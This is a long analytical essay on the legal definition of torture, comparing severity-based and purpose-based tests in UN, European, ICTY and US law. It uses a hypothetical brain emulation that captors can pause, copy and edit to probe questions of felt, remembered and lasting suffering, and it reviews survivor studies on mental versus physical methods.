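A European court would decide mainly by how much the courier suffered, so it would probably call the eleven days inhuman treatment rather than torture. Several UN experts think this is the wrong test, because inhuman treatment can hurt as much as torture. They think torture differs because somebody deliberately uses a helpless person's suffering to get something. The officers did that to the courier, so on this view they tortured it, provided its suffering was severe.

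### Two tests

No definition of torture is universally accepted, but most legal frameworks require severe suffering, intention and a prohibited purpose (Lazumirskyi, 2025). Both sides of the debate largely agree on these elements. They disagree about whether severity or purpose separates torture from other ill-treatment.

Since Ireland v. United Kingdom (1978, paragraph 167), the European Court of Human Rights has distinguished torture from other ill-treatment mainly by the intensity of the suffering. According to a Council of Europe digest, the Court now considers purpose "in addition to" severity, so ill-treating a captive to get information is torture only if the suffering is severe enough. Muntean, in a dissertation on torture in interrogations, concludes that severity prevails in the case law and that purpose and intention are secondary. Muntean also found that judges have largely measured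 severity by the number and gravity of injuries or the number of acts, an approach that would not help a prisoner without a body to injure.

The purpose test comes from Manfred Nowak, who was Special Rapporteur on torture before Méndez and Melzer. In 2005 Nowak suggested that the captors' purpose and the victim's powerlessness distinguish torture from other ill-treatment, not how much pain the captors cause. Melzer took the same position in paragraph 30 of his 2020 report to the UN Human Rights Council, and added the perpetrator's intention. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *The Element of Severe Pain in the Definition of Torture* (2021), guidelines for practitioners, likewise treats severity as an aggravating factor but not the "determinative differentiator".

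The purpose test still requires severe suffering, because Article 1 does, so mild distress cannot be torture, whatever its purpose. But once a court finds that the suffering was severe, it does not have to measure how severe. A court that applies the severity test must also decide whether the suffering was bad enough to count as torture rather than other ill-treatment.

Article 1 never mentions powerlessness, but Melzer quotes a legal commentary which argues that every purpose the article lists assumes a victim who is at least under the torturer's factual control. Police may use reasonable force on a man who is fighting them off. Once he is handcuffed, they lose that justification, and any pain they cause him probably serves some other purpose.

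### What the treaty texts support

Article 1 of the UN treaty refers to severity, intention and purpose, while Article 16, on other ill-treatment, mentions none of them. Supporters of the severity test can point out that the absence of "severe" from Article 16 suggests that ill-treatment can involve less suffering. But under this wording, treatment can fall short of torture either because the suffering was not severe enough or because it was not inflicted for a purpose, and neither the severity test nor the purpose test covers both cases.

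The tests lead to different results when captors cause severe suffering for a purpose. In these cases, the wording of Article 1 supports Nowak and Melzer, since it does not require *very* severe suffering. The European Court's phrase "very serious and cruel" seems to set a higher threshold, although in *Selmouni* the Court also used the UN definition and did not treat the two as different.

The other textual argument concerns the UN's 1975 declaration against torture, a non-binding forerunner of the treaty. The declaration calls torture an "aggravated and deliberate form" of ill-treatment, as the European Court pointed out in 1978. Melzer replies that "aggravated" can mean a worse wrong rather than more pain, because the torturer uses pain as a tool. His reading is possible, and the word "deliberate" supports it a little, but the phrase fits both theories and so is weak evidence for either.

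Melzer cites Article 1 of the 1984 treaty as the source of the word "aggravated", but the word comes from the 1975 declaration. The states that turned the declaration into a binding treaty left out the sentence containing it, though they may have done so for reasons other than rejecting the word. Melzer could have made the better point that a lawyer who relies on "aggravated" is relying on a text that the treaty replaced.

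Melzer's authorities for the purpose test are also rather narrow. Paragraph 30 cites earlier Special Rapporteur reports by Nowak and Melzer himself, and a commentary that Nowak co-edited. The Committee against Torture is less committed to that test. In its second general comment, it states that ill-treatment "differs in the severity of pain and suffering" from torture, which supports the severity test, and "may not require proof of impermissible purposes", which supports the purpose test more tentatively. The Committee also calls the discriminatory use of violence or abuse an important factor in deciding whether an act is torture, and this factor has more to do with the reason for the abuse than with how much it hurts.

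The Committee may not have felt much need to choose between severity and purpose. It says that the line between torture and ill-treatment is often unclear and that the conditions that produce one frequently make the other easier, so it wants states to take the same preventive measures against both.

### How the Yugoslavia tribunal measured severity

Criminal courts need a clearer line between torture and other ill-treatment, because they convict individuals of one crime or the other. The UN Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993 to try crimes from the wars there. One of its cases concerned three camps that Serb forces ran near Prijedor in Bosnia in 1992. More than 3,334 detainees passed through one of them, Omarska, in under three months, and almost all of them were beaten.

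The ICTY's digest, *The Prosecutor v. Miroslav Kvocka, Milojica Kos, Mlado Radic, Zoran Zigic* (2001), reports that the judges required severe suffering, intention and a prohibited purpose for torture, and held that cruel treatment needs a lower degree of suffering. They therefore separated the two by severity, with purpose as a further condition for torture. They didn't have to say how much lower the degree of suffering was for cruel treatment, because neither side disputed that guards had tortured detainees. They also blurred the distinction by finding, under the heading of cruel treatment, that psychological abuse, humiliation and the conditions in the camps had caused "severe pain and suffering", the level they required for torture.

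The Kvočka judges did explain how to measure severity. The Case Matrix Network, which collects rulings on international crimes, quotes them as saying that a court must first consider the objective severity of the harm. The court can then consider subjective criteria, such as the effect on the particular victim and sometimes the victim's age, sex or health. The judges did not define "objective", but presumably meant how bad the treatment was, leaving aside who the victim was.

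They accepted that mental harm can be enough, and gave the example of forcing someone to watch a relative being severely mistreated. They also cited an earlier trial, *Furundžija*, in which the tribunal held that soldiers had tortured a man by making him watch sexual attacks on a woman he knew. This comes close to a finding of purely mental torture, but the judges in that trial also considered physical attacks on the man.

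On appeal in another case, *Kunarac*, the defendants argued that suffering must be visible long after the event. The judges rejected this, holding that some acts establish suffering "per se", according to *Requirement of Pain and Suffering*, an extract published by the IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work. Rape is one such act, so a prosecutor who has proved it does not also need a medical certificate to prove severe suffering.

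The courier's lawyer wants a court to treat total sensory deprivation the same way, and there is some support for this. In the Čelebići camp case, the tribunal's judges repeated a list that the Special Rapporteur drew up in 1986 of acts severe enough to be torture. It includes "total isolation and sensory deprivation" and keeping someone constantly uncertain about space and time. Casey-Maslen's *The Prohibition of Torture and Ill-Treatment under International Law* reproduces part of the UN's current manual on investigating torture, which also lists prolonged deprivation of sound, light and sense of time among common forms of torture.

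The Čelebići judges, however, warned against deciding cases from a list. They quoted the lawyer Nigel Rodley, who wrote that a catalogue of horrific practices would merely challenge "the ingenuity of the torturers". Every practice on these lists is also there because of how humans react to it. The Kunarac judges could presume that rape causes severe suffering because nobody seriously doubts it, but a government would certainly doubt that darkness causes an emulation severe suffering.

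Other rulings of the tribunal make the two tests less distinct. The judges in *Mrkšić* and *Martić* included the victim's "position of inferiority" among the factors that make suffering severe, and the *Mrkšić* judges added whether the ill-treatment was premeditated and institutionalised. A court can therefore also consider powerlessness and planning under the severity test, as evidence of how much the victim suffered.

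### Does torture require extreme pain?

Radoslav Brđanin, a Bosnian Serb politician, tried to raise the threshold. ICTY's *Summary of Appeals Chamber Judgement for Radoslav Brđanin* (2007) reports that he challenged "severe pain or suffering" as the level for torture, and relied partly on a memorandum from the US Justice Department. The appeal judges held that "severe" was the correct level under customary international law, the unwritten law that binds all states. They added that the United States had withdrawn the memorandum, and that one state could not have changed customary law anyway. (They did overturn his convictions for torture in the camps, but only because nobody had shown that the guards knew of his attitude.)

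Under the tribunal's ruling, the courier's captors could not defend themselves by arguing that torture requires agony. But the judges did not explain how a court recognises severe suffering, beyond saying that this depends on the facts of each case.

### What goes wrong with each test

Suppose an officer tells a hungry suspect that he can have lunch when he answers the question. The officer is acting deliberately, for a listed purpose, against somebody who cannot leave. Under the purpose test, only the requirement of severe suffering stops this from being torture, and Melzer sets that requirement low. He excludes discomfort that is "clearly incapable" of achieving a torturer's purposes, but delaying lunch might well make a frightened teenager answer. A court could reasonably set a higher minimum than Melzer's, but it would then still have to measure suffering.

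Some European judges worry about this kind of dilution. Malinverni, Rozakis and Jebens (2010) agreed in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Malinverni, Joined by Judges Rozakis and Jebens* that a state had violated Article 3, but refused to call the treatment torture. They wanted to reserve the word for the most serious violations to avoid trivialising it. Nowak and Melzer could accept that principle, since a violation can be serious because of what the captor was doing as well as how much it hurt.

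The severity test has a different weakness, which is that governments benefit from stopping just short of the threshold and from persuading people that it is high. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Torture, inhuman and degrading treatment* notes that states often interpret the pain threshold restrictively. The memorandum that Brđanin cited appears to have been the U.S. Department of Justice's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), which told the White House that only acts "of an extreme nature" were torture. Its replacement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A*, concluded that severe pain is not limited to "excruciating or agonizing" pain.

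The severity test also favours captors whose methods work quickly. Casey-Maslen quotes rules for torture attributed to a French army captain in Algeria, one of which was that it should stop as soon as the prisoner had talked. A prisoner who gives in after ten minutes, as Gäfgen did, will usually have suffered less than one who holds out for a week. Under a pure severity test, the first prisoner's captors are therefore less likely to count as torturers, although they did the same thing for the same reason and would presumably have carried on. The European Court reduces this problem by considering the method as well as its effects, but the short duration of the threat probably still helped Germany.

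Matscher (1978), in *Case of Ireland v. the United Kingdom Separate Opinion of Judge Matscher*, argued that refined methods need less pain to work. If he is right, the severity test will tend to miss the most skilful torture.

Governments can narrow a purpose test too. According to Casey-Maslen, Chinese law counts only the forcible extraction of a confession as torture, and Afghanistan's penal code has a similar limit. The open list of purposes in Article 1 is much wider.

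It is less clear whether the purpose test covers cruelty for its own sake. Casey-Maslen defines torture as "purposive pain" and distinguishes it from the agony a sadist inflicts, whereas Matscher expressly included sadism among the reasons for torture. In practice, a sadistic guard is often also punishing or intimidating the prisoner. The Kvočka judges also counted humiliation as a prohibited purpose, so few sadists fall outside the definition.

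The table shows how the European Court graded some of the cases already described and how a court might grade them under the purpose test.

| Treatment | Deliberate, purposeful and against a captive? | European Court | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five techniques, 1971 | Yes | Inhuman and degrading | Torture |
| Beating of Selmouni, 1991 | Yes | Torture | Torture |
| Threat to Gäfgen, 2002 | Yes | Inhuman | Torture, if ten minutes of fear was severe |
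| Overcrowding in *Dougoz* | Apparently not purposeful | Breach of Article 3, not torture | Not torture |
| Uncertainty about missing relatives | Usually no purpose, and not captives | Inhuman | Usually not torture |

The five techniques and the threat to Gäfgen are the cases most likely to change, and both involved interrogators who wanted information. Casey-Maslen reports Nowak's estimate that 90 per cent of torture today is done to extract information or a confession. If that is roughly right, purpose describes torture well, but the estimate doesn't show that purpose separates torture from lesser ill-treatment, because interrogators also have a purpose when they use milder ill-treatment.

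On balance, the purpose test fits the wording of the UN treaty better where captors have caused severe suffering to get something, but the severity test has more support from judges. A lawyer for the courier would therefore do better to argue the purpose test before the Committee against Torture than before the European Court.

### A prisoner its captors can pause, copy and edit

An emulation would be more helpless than almost any human prisoner. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, starts from a philosophical definition on which one person is vulnerable to another if they need something to flourish that only the other can provide and is free to withhold. The courier needed light, sound and company, which only the officers could supply, and the officers chose to cut them off.

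The officers would control much more than the room. Chomanski quotes the brain emulation researcher Anders Sandberg, who warns that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's mental states, or copy it without its knowledge. Chomanski also quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who describe the "godlike powers" of someone who can directly adjust a simulated being's psychology or return its world to an earlier saved point.

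A human prisoner can at least shut his eyes, refuse food or keep a secret from his guards. The courier's captors could pause it while they planned their next question. If it refused to answer, they could restart it from a copy saved before the refusal, or perhaps edit it to be less stubborn.

Melzer accepts that captors do not need to be near the victim. He cites body-worn devices that deliver electric shocks by remote control, and quotes an earlier report that describes their effect as "complete subjugation". Chomanski imagines a more powerful device, an undetectable implant that lets someone else alter a person's moods, intelligence and personality or kill them at the press of a button. Someone running an emulation could do all of this with the computer's ordinary controls.

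Powerlessness is easy to prove, but it is almost useless for distinguishing torture from lesser ill-treatment. An emulation is equally helpless whether its captors leave it in darkness for eleven days, turn off its radio for an evening, or treat it kindly. Chomanski points out that vulnerability can come in degrees. An emulation would be less vulnerable, for example, if several independent people could supply what it needs, or if rules limited the operator's discretion. A judge who controlled access to the server might make the emulation a little safer, but only if the judge could stop its captors in time.

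Intention and purpose don't help much with grading either. Article 1 requires intention, so it would exclude accidental suffering, however bad. That could matter a great deal, since Chomanski reports the worry that researchers might cause enormous suffering in artificial minds without realising it. But the courier's captors acted deliberately and told it what they wanted, so the only question left for the court would be whether the courier's suffering was severe.

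A court that applied the severity test would have a harder job, since it would also have to place that suffering on a scale that judges have built from human cases. The operator's ability to pause and copy the courier would make this more difficult. Pausing the courier for a month would add nothing to its experience, so the dates in the log would be a poor guide to how long it suffered. If the officers kept a hundred copies in darkness for an hour each, there would be a hundred victims of a short ordeal, and courts usually assess severity by what each victim went through.

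Editing would also affect the subjective criteria that the Kvočka judges described. Courts consider a victim's health and resilience because captors ordinarily have to take people as they find them. The courier's captors could make it more resilient before they put out the lights, then argue that it was too tough to have suffered much. They could also make it more fragile, so that a mild threat caused terror.

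This kind of manipulation would be less useful if the court considered objective severity first, as the Kvočka judges did. The court could ask what eleven days of silence and darkness would do to a typical person, and disregard changes the officers had made. But it would need evidence that the comparison with a typical person was fair, and neither the officers' purpose nor their control over the courier would provide it.

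## Must the suffering be felt, remembered or lasting?

Captors who could edit an emulation, or restart it from a saved copy, might erase every trace of an agonising day, or get what they wanted from it without distressing it at all. These problems seldom arise with humans, because torture victims have usually felt the torture, remember it and carry some damage from it. Article 1 of the UN Convention against Torture requires only "severe pain or suffering". United States law also requires lasting harm, while under Nils Melzer's 2020 UN report on psychological torture, harm that the victim never felt would qualify.

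### The American definition

In 1988 the Reagan administration sent the UN treaty to the Senate with a proposed "understanding", a statement of how the United States reads a treaty it is joining. It would have limited torture to acts intended to cause "excruciating and agonizing" suffering. According to Luban and Shue's *Mental Torture* (2011), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought this threshold was too high. The George H. W. Bush administration then dropped the phrase and proposed a special rule for mental suffering. The United States ratified the treaty on those terms in 1994, and Congress put almost the same words into the criminal law.

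The U.S. torture statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2340, defines severe mental pain or suffering as "prolonged mental harm" resulting from one of four causes. Congress was thinking of human victims, but captors could use versions of all four on a mind without a body.

| Cause listed in section 2340 | A version for a mind without a body |
|---|---|
| Inflicting or threatening severe physical pain or suffering | Sending it pain signals, or threatening to |
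| Using drugs or other methods "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality", or threatening to | Cutting off its senses or editing its character |
| Threatening imminent death | Threatening to delete it, if deletion counts as death |
| Threatening that another person will imminently suffer death, severe physical pain or mind-altering procedures | Threatening a living relative or another emulation |

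The crime covers only acts outside the United States, and the torturer must "specifically" intend the suffering. It carries up to twenty years in prison. If the victim dies, the sentence can be life in prison or death.

In February 1996 the Netherlands and Sweden objected to the American understanding, declaring that it did not reduce the United States' obligations under the treaty. According to the UN Human Rights Council report, the Committee against Torture later rejected the understanding as too narrow and said that psychological torture cannot be limited to prolonged mental harm. The wording of the treaty supports the Committee. Article 1 covers "any act" that inflicts severe mental suffering for a prohibited purpose, and does not mention lasting harm.

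### Months, years or less

In its 2002 memorandum on interrogation, the U.S. Department of Justice made the American test even harder to meet. It advised the White House that the mental harm had to last for "months or even years". Post-traumatic stress disorder or chronic depression "might" be enough, but the strain of a long and intense interrogation would not. The interrogator also had to intend the lasting harm, so an honest belief that no such harm would result was a complete defence. Interrogators could show their good faith by reading the professional literature, consulting experts or reviewing past experience.

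The U.S. Department of Justice replaced that memorandum in 2004 and dropped the requirement that the harm last "months or even years". It still thought that the harm must have "some lasting duration", that courts should not presume such harm just because one of the four causes was present, and that no other cause could count.

In one court case, four men still had symptoms such as nightmares and anxiety about ten years after their captors beat them and played Russian roulette with them. The court found that this was mental torture. In another case, fighters kidnapped a fourteen-year-old and, over the next three to four years, forced the child to take drugs and made death threats. The court counted the harm during those years as prolonged, so harm need not outlast the ordeal if the ordeal is long enough.

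The third ruling, *Villeda Aldana v. Fresh Del Monte Produce* (2003), went the other way. Captors had held the claimants at gunpoint overnight and repeatedly threatened to kill them. A trial judge in Florida accepted that this was an "ordeal" but rejected the claim because nobody had alleged any lasting damage. An appeal court revived the torture claim in 2005, so the ruling has little authority now, but it shows how requiring lasting damage can defeat a claim. Most people would think that a night of believing one is about to be shot could involve severe mental suffering, even without lasting damage.

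### Harm in place of suffering

David Luban and Henry Shue call the American definition a "substitution trick" because it applies the treaty's words "mental pain or suffering" to an effect that suffering may or may not have. They give the example of a parent who sees a child die in an accident caused by the parent's own carelessness. The parent's suffering is the anguish itself. We can infer from the cause that it must be terrible, and later symptoms may confirm this.

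Congress required mental harm to be prolonged but set no such requirement for physical pain. A prosecutor who proves that an officer gave a prisoner agonising electric shocks need not prove that the prisoner was still unwell a year later. Luban and Shue attribute the difference to a "materialist bias", a phrase Melzer later took from them. They also think the rule on intention allows nearly everyone to escape liability. An interrogator who wants a name has no reason to want the prisoner to be depressed long afterwards, so only a sadist, or someone with a special hatred of the victim, would intend the harm that the statute requires.

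The list of causes also leaves odd gaps. At Guantánamo an interrogator told Mohamedou Ould Slahi that he would disappear "down a very dark hole", that his electronic files would be deleted and that everyone would forget he had existed. Military investigators concluded that this was not torture under US law. Luban and Shue think the investigators were probably right about the law, since a threat of oblivion is not a threat of death, physical torture or drugging. But deleting an emulation's files might well kill it, so the statute could cover the same threat made to an emulation.

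The government's best defence is that criminal law must be precise. Mark Richard, a senior Justice Department official, told the Senate in 1990 that mental pain is "by its nature subjective", and that what devastates one person may seem trivial to another. A defendant who faces twenty years in prison is entitled to know what the law forbids. Luban and Shue reply that juries already have to judge how severe physical pain was, and that mental suffering is often visible. Agents reported, for example, that one detainee had torn out his hair and was lying in it. Experts who have examined many torture victims can also testify. The reply is persuasive for human beings. Lasting harm is good evidence that somebody suffered, so a jury should hear about it, but the crime should not require it.

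### Breaking a personality

Luban later read the same statute more generously. In *Personality Disruption as Mental Torture*, Luban and Newell (2019) focus on the second cause it lists, procedures calculated to disrupt the personality. They think Congress included it mainly because America's Cold War enemies had used such procedures on captured Americans. The CIA had also studied these procedures, and one of its training manuals explained how irregular meals and sleep could disorient a prisoner and destroy his capacity to resist. In 1985 the agency added a sentence to the manual admitting that this causes serious psychological damage and "therefore is a form of torture".

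After September 2001 the CIA tried to produce "learned helplessness" in its prisoners. According to its cables, Abu Zubaydah would walk to the waterboarding table without being told when an interrogator raised an eyebrow, and would lie flat when the interrogator snapped his fingers twice. The CIA took this as a sign that he was "compliant". Luban and Newell argue that such a broken state is itself prolonged mental harm if it lasts for the days or weeks of an interrogation, even if no doctor diagnoses an illness.

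They also answer the defence that interrogators might raise, that they wanted compliance and not harm. Somebody who deliberately breaks a prisoner's arm cannot claim that he did not mean to injure the man, and the same is true of deliberately breaking a personality. This avoids much of the difficulty that Luban and Shue had identified, though only for one of the four causes. The reading is sensible, but it had hardly been tested in court. By 2019 prosecutors had brought only one case under the statute, against a defendant who had committed horrifying physical torture, and they had not charged him with mental torture.

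The courier's lawyer could use this reading. Luban and Shue think the second cause "surely" covers prolonged sensory deprivation, which the captors used to break the courier's will. If the courier fell apart on the second day and stayed that way until the eleventh, the lawyer could fairly argue that the harm was prolonged. If it held out until the last hour and recovered as soon as the lights came on, the American test would be much harder to meet.

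### A day that the victim cannot remember

Suppose the officers save a copy of the courier on Monday evening. On Tuesday they make it suffer severely until it gives them the name. That night they shut it down and start Monday's copy, which has no memory of Tuesday, no nightmares and no damage.

Under Article 1, none of this tidying up matters. The definition is met once officials have intentionally inflicted severe suffering for a prohibited purpose, and they had done that by Tuesday night. In *Kunarac*, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges similarly refused to require that suffering still be visible long after the event. If interrogators tortured a human prisoner and then gave him a drug that erased the memory, few people would say that he had not been tortured.

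The courier's treatment would probably not meet the American test. The restored courier has suffered no mental harm, and Tuesday's courier was harmed for a few hours at most. The backup would also help the officers deny that they had the required intention. On the reasoning of the 2002 memorandum, they would have a complete defence if they honestly believed that no lasting harm would follow. Interrogators of human prisoners could seldom be sure of that, but officers who had planned from the start to restore the courier could be almost certain of it, and they could produce the backup to prove their good faith.

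A prosecutor could still try several arguments. Luban and Newell think a jury might find that an especially grievous harm had become "prolonged" in less than days. If the software ran fast enough, the courier might have experienced months during that one Tuesday, and section 2340 does not specify whose time counts. The prosecutor might also point out that Tuesday's courier never recovered, because the officers switched it off while it was still in that state.

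The last argument raises the question of who was switched off. If Tuesday's courier was a separate person from the one who woke on Wednesday, the officers may have killed somebody. That would be very serious, but it would not turn a few hours of harm into prolonged harm. If they were one person, that person lost a day's memories. A court applying Article 1 might not need to decide between these views, since on either one a person was suffering on Tuesday.

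The officers could also repeat the interrogation by starting Monday's copy every morning for fifty days, trying a different form of pressure each time and learning from their mistakes. The American definition might not cover any of those days, and the courier could not complain about them because it would not know they had happened. Investigators would have to rely on the logs, or on a copy of the courier saved on one of those evenings. To hear that copy's evidence, a court would have to wake it, and the copy would think it was still being interrogated.

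A prisoner whose captors could undo damage whenever they liked provides a better argument against requiring lasting harm than most human cases do. With human victims, a government can say that severe mental suffering nearly always leaves some damage, so the requirement excludes few real cases. Damage would not be a reliable sign of suffering if the captors could erase it.

### Harm that nobody feels

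Captors might also damage a mind without making it suffer. Melzer argues in paragraphs 31 to 33 of his report to the UN Human Rights Council that this can be torture too.

Melzer begins with existing treaties. The article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights that bans torture also forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent. This ban covers painless experiments too, but Melzer concedes that the article does not settle whether such an experiment is torture or lesser ill-treatment. Article 2 of the Inter-American torture convention, the definition that helped Maritza Urrutia, is much clearer because it expressly includes painless methods of obliterating a personality or diminishing someone's capacities. Melzer also cites the US clause on disrupting the personality, and notes that the Committee against Torture rejected the US definition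 without deciding whether such procedures could be torture if the victim felt nothing.

In paragraph 32, Melzer thinks that advances in drugs, neurotechnology and artificial intelligence may allow torturers to suppress a victim's experience or memory of suffering and still achieve the purposes of torture. He considers it incompatible with the ban's purpose to excuse the profound disruption of someone's "mental identity, capacity or autonomy" only because the captors had numbed the victim or made them forget. In paragraph 33, he concludes that "objectively inflicted mental harm alone" can reach the threshold of severe mental suffering. He thinks that even below that threshold, deliberately harming a mind for a purpose would almost always be cruel, inhuman or degrading.

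The Inter-American text supports Melzer less than it seems to. The states that wrote it in 1985 wanted to cover painless methods and said so explicitly. The UN treaty, adopted a year earlier, contains nothing similar, so a government could reasonably infer that its Article 1 does not cover such methods.

A more basic objection is that suffering has to feel like something. Luban and Shue argue that terror, grief and despair are forms of suffering because of how bad they feel, and that American law was wrong to substitute "harm" for the experience. They wrote nine years before Melzer's report and were criticising a different definition, but their argument applies to his because paragraph 33 also substitutes harm for suffering.

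Melzer has a good answer to part of this. He adds harm as an alternative to suffering, so nobody loses protection, whereas the American definition replaces suffering with harm and leaves a person who suffers terribly but recovers unprotected. He could also point out that "suffering" does not always refer to a feeling. A dictionary quoted in the Justice Department's 2004 memorandum defines it partly as submission to "affliction, pain, loss", and we say that somebody in a coma has suffered brain damage.

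In Article 1's phrase "severe pain or suffering", "suffering" most naturally means something the victim consciously experiences. If a government surgeon amputated a prisoner's hand under general anaesthetic as a punishment, it would be an atrocity, and the prisoner's dread beforehand and anguish afterwards could easily make it torture. But it is much less natural to say he was suffering severely while unconscious. Melzer's argument from the treaty's purpose is stronger than his argument from its words. A human rights body might accept the argument from purpose, but a criminal court should be slower to convict anyone on that basis.

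### Rewriting the courier

An emulation would allow a purer case than the surgeon's. The officers pause the courier, so that it experiences nothing, and edit its loyalties. When they restart it, it thinks its old secrecy was silly and gladly gives them the name. It was not afraid beforehand and has no regrets afterwards. According to one cable, the CIA wanted to break "any will or ability" of its prisoner to resist. It used weeks of abuse to do so, whereas the officers remove the courier's will to resist without making it suffer.

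On the ordinary meaning of Article 1, this is not torture, because no one suffered. On Melzer's view it could be, because the officers deliberately destroyed the courier's autonomy to get information. Under the Inter-American convention, the answer would depend largely on the size of the edit. Rewriting the whole character would obliterate the victim's personality, but changing a single loyalty might not. A lawyer could still argue that the smaller edit diminished the courier's mental capacity to decide for itself.

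American law might cover the painless edit but not the day of agony that the officers erased, the opposite of what the wording of Article 1 suggests. Section 2340 defines severe mental suffering as prolonged mental harm, and the effect of a permanent edit is certainly prolonged. Luban and Newell also point out that the statute's word "profoundly" refers to how thoroughly a procedure disrupts the personality, not how much it hurts.

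One would still have to show that the edit was harmful. Luban and Newell observe that a drug which quickly makes a sad person happy may profoundly disrupt that person's personality without harming them. The edited courier might say the same of its own change, but its contentment is poor evidence because the officers' edit produced it. A better test is whether the courier would have agreed to the change beforehand, and someone determined to keep a secret would plainly not agree to lose that determination. Luban and Newell regard losing one's free will to interrogators as self-evidently a mental harm, and in their terms the courier has suffered that loss.

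So the edit is a grave wrong, and it resembles torture in an important way. Luban and Shue believe that the special evil of mental torture is the attempt to break down and "occupy" the victim's personality, and the officers have done this more completely than any human interrogator could. Perez-Sales includes "continuity of self" among the human needs that coercive technology can attack. But none of this shows that the courier suffered, so it may be more accurate to call the edit inhuman or degrading treatment, which Article 16 of the UN treaty forbids without mentioning pain or suffering.

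The officers would have a weaker case if they told the courier what they were about to do. It might then spend the hour before the pause terrified of becoming someone who would betray its friends, and that terror would be suffering in the ordinary sense. Section 2340 also lists the threat of such a procedure as a cause of mental torture. The officers could still say that an hour of fear, which their edit then removed, was not prolonged.

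## What do studies of torture survivors show about mental and physical methods?

Courts have to judge how severe mental suffering was, but few judges have experienced torture or long isolation. Many survivors have been through both physical and mental methods, so they can compare the two. Survivors surveyed by the psychiatrist Metin Başoğlu and colleagues rated mock executions and isolation as at least as distressing as beatings. The researchers also concluded that physical pain adds little to the long-term damage, but their evidence for this is much weaker.

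### Survivors of the Yugoslav wars

*Torture vs Other Cruel, Inhuman, and Degrading Treatment* (Başoğlu, Livanou and Crnobarić, 2007) covers 279 torture survivors from Sarajevo, Banja Luka, Rijeka and Belgrade. Most were men, and nearly two-thirds had been prisoners of war. They were interviewed an average of eight years after they were last tortured.

The interviewers asked about 46 kinds of ill-treatment. Survivors rated each kind they had experienced for distress, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme), and for loss of control, from 0 (completely in control) to 4 (entirely helpless). Control included anything a prisoner could do or think to make the experience more bearable, so even someone in chains might have a little.

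| Method | Survivors who experienced it | Average distress | Average loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shocks | 23 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Mock execution | 86 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Beating | 245 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Isolation | 91 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Blindfolding | 70 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Sleep deprivation | 194 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Forced standing | 211 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Loud music | 89 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Food deprivation | 206 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

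The courier's lawyer would point to isolation, which survivors found as distressing as beating. The last five rows roughly correspond to the five techniques in the Irish case, and all of them score below beating. A government could cite these scores to support the 1978 judgment, but the judges did not call the Palace Barracks beatings torture either. Ratings of single methods also don't measure the effect of using five together.

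Survivors rated most methods near the top of the scale, which limits what these averages can show. A survivor who gives isolation the maximum score of 4 cannot record that electric shocks were twice as bad. The scale is therefore least able to distinguish between the worst experiences, and the torture threshold lies somewhere among them.

### Did physical torture do more lasting damage?

The researchers also looked for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), an illness in which people relive a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. They left out 49 people whose worst memory was of another wartime event, and divided the remaining 230 into three groups.

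| Treatment | People | PTSD when interviewed | PTSD at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-physical methods only | 20 | 45% | 60% |
| Non-physical methods and beating | 44 | 43% | 70% |
| Non-physical methods and other physical torture, usually with beating | 166 | 60% | 79% |

The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Başoğlu and colleagues then treated the groups as three steps on a severity scale and adjusted for age, sex, education and the survivors' overall ratings of distress and control. Each step up multiplied the odds of current PTSD by 1.41, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.89, a slight reduction, to 2.25, more than double. Each one-point increase in the loss-of-control rating multiplied the odds by 1.70, with an interval from 1.23 to 2.35. The researchers concluded that helplessness predicted lasting illness but physical torture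 did not.

The result for helplessness is fairly convincing, but the result for physical torture is not, because its confidence interval includes a doubling of the odds and so can't rule out a large effect. Adjusting for distress and helplessness may also have hidden part of the effect, since electric shocks presumably damage people partly by causing those feelings. Before that adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.51 and only just missed statistical significance.

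The comparison also depends heavily on the twenty people who reported no physical torture. Nine of them had PTSD when interviewed, but with a group that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 68 per cent. Even these twenty had gone through an average of nearly twelve kinds of ill-treatment, including some that involved the body, such as stress positions.

Torturers normally mix methods. *Reported Methods, Distributions, and Frequencies of Torture Globally*, a review of 266 studies, found an average of 3.6 methods per victim, so it is very hard to find victims whose torturers used only one method, let alone a purely mental one.

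### Why loss of control might matter

Başoğlu and colleagues think physical and mental methods work in much the same way. Both frighten prisoners and leave them no way to predict, avoid or soften what comes next. A blindfold makes a beating worse because the prisoner can't see the blows coming. Humiliation may have a similar effect, since a prisoner who can't safely show anger feels helpless. The theory draws partly on experiments in which restraining animals made uncontrollable stress more harmful to them.

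An earlier study from the same group, *Psychological effects of torture*, compared 55 tortured political activists in Turkey with 55 similar activists who had not been tortured. The tortured activists had experienced an average of 23 forms of torture, yet two-thirds never developed PTSD. The researchers attribute this to psychological preparation, which gave the activists some control over how they coped.

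*The effects of perceived torture controllability on symptom severity of posttraumatic stress* (Le, Morina and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern among 108 refugees and asylum seekers at two clinics in Zurich. Those who remembered having less control during torture had worse symptoms, partly because they had been more afraid. But all these studies rely on memory, and people who are ill now may remember feeling more helpless than they did at the time. Başoğlu's interviewers tried to limit this by asking in detail what each person had done to cope. That probably helped, but it can't fully solve the problem eight years later.

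If the theory is right, the courier was in a very bad position. It could not move away, call out to anyone else or tell when the darkness would end, and it could change its surroundings only by giving up the name. It could still recite poems or count, as human prisoners do, and a courier trained to resist interrogation might suffer less.

### What counts as physical?

In *A multivariate contextual analysis of torture* (2009), Başoğlu extended the work to 432 survivors. According to Medical Xpress' *Cruel and inhuman treatment causes more mental damage than physical torture* (2009), 230 came from the former Yugoslavia and 202 had been detained in Turkey after the military coup of the early 1980s. The Yugoslav group appears to be the same 230 people as before, so the study was only partly a new test.

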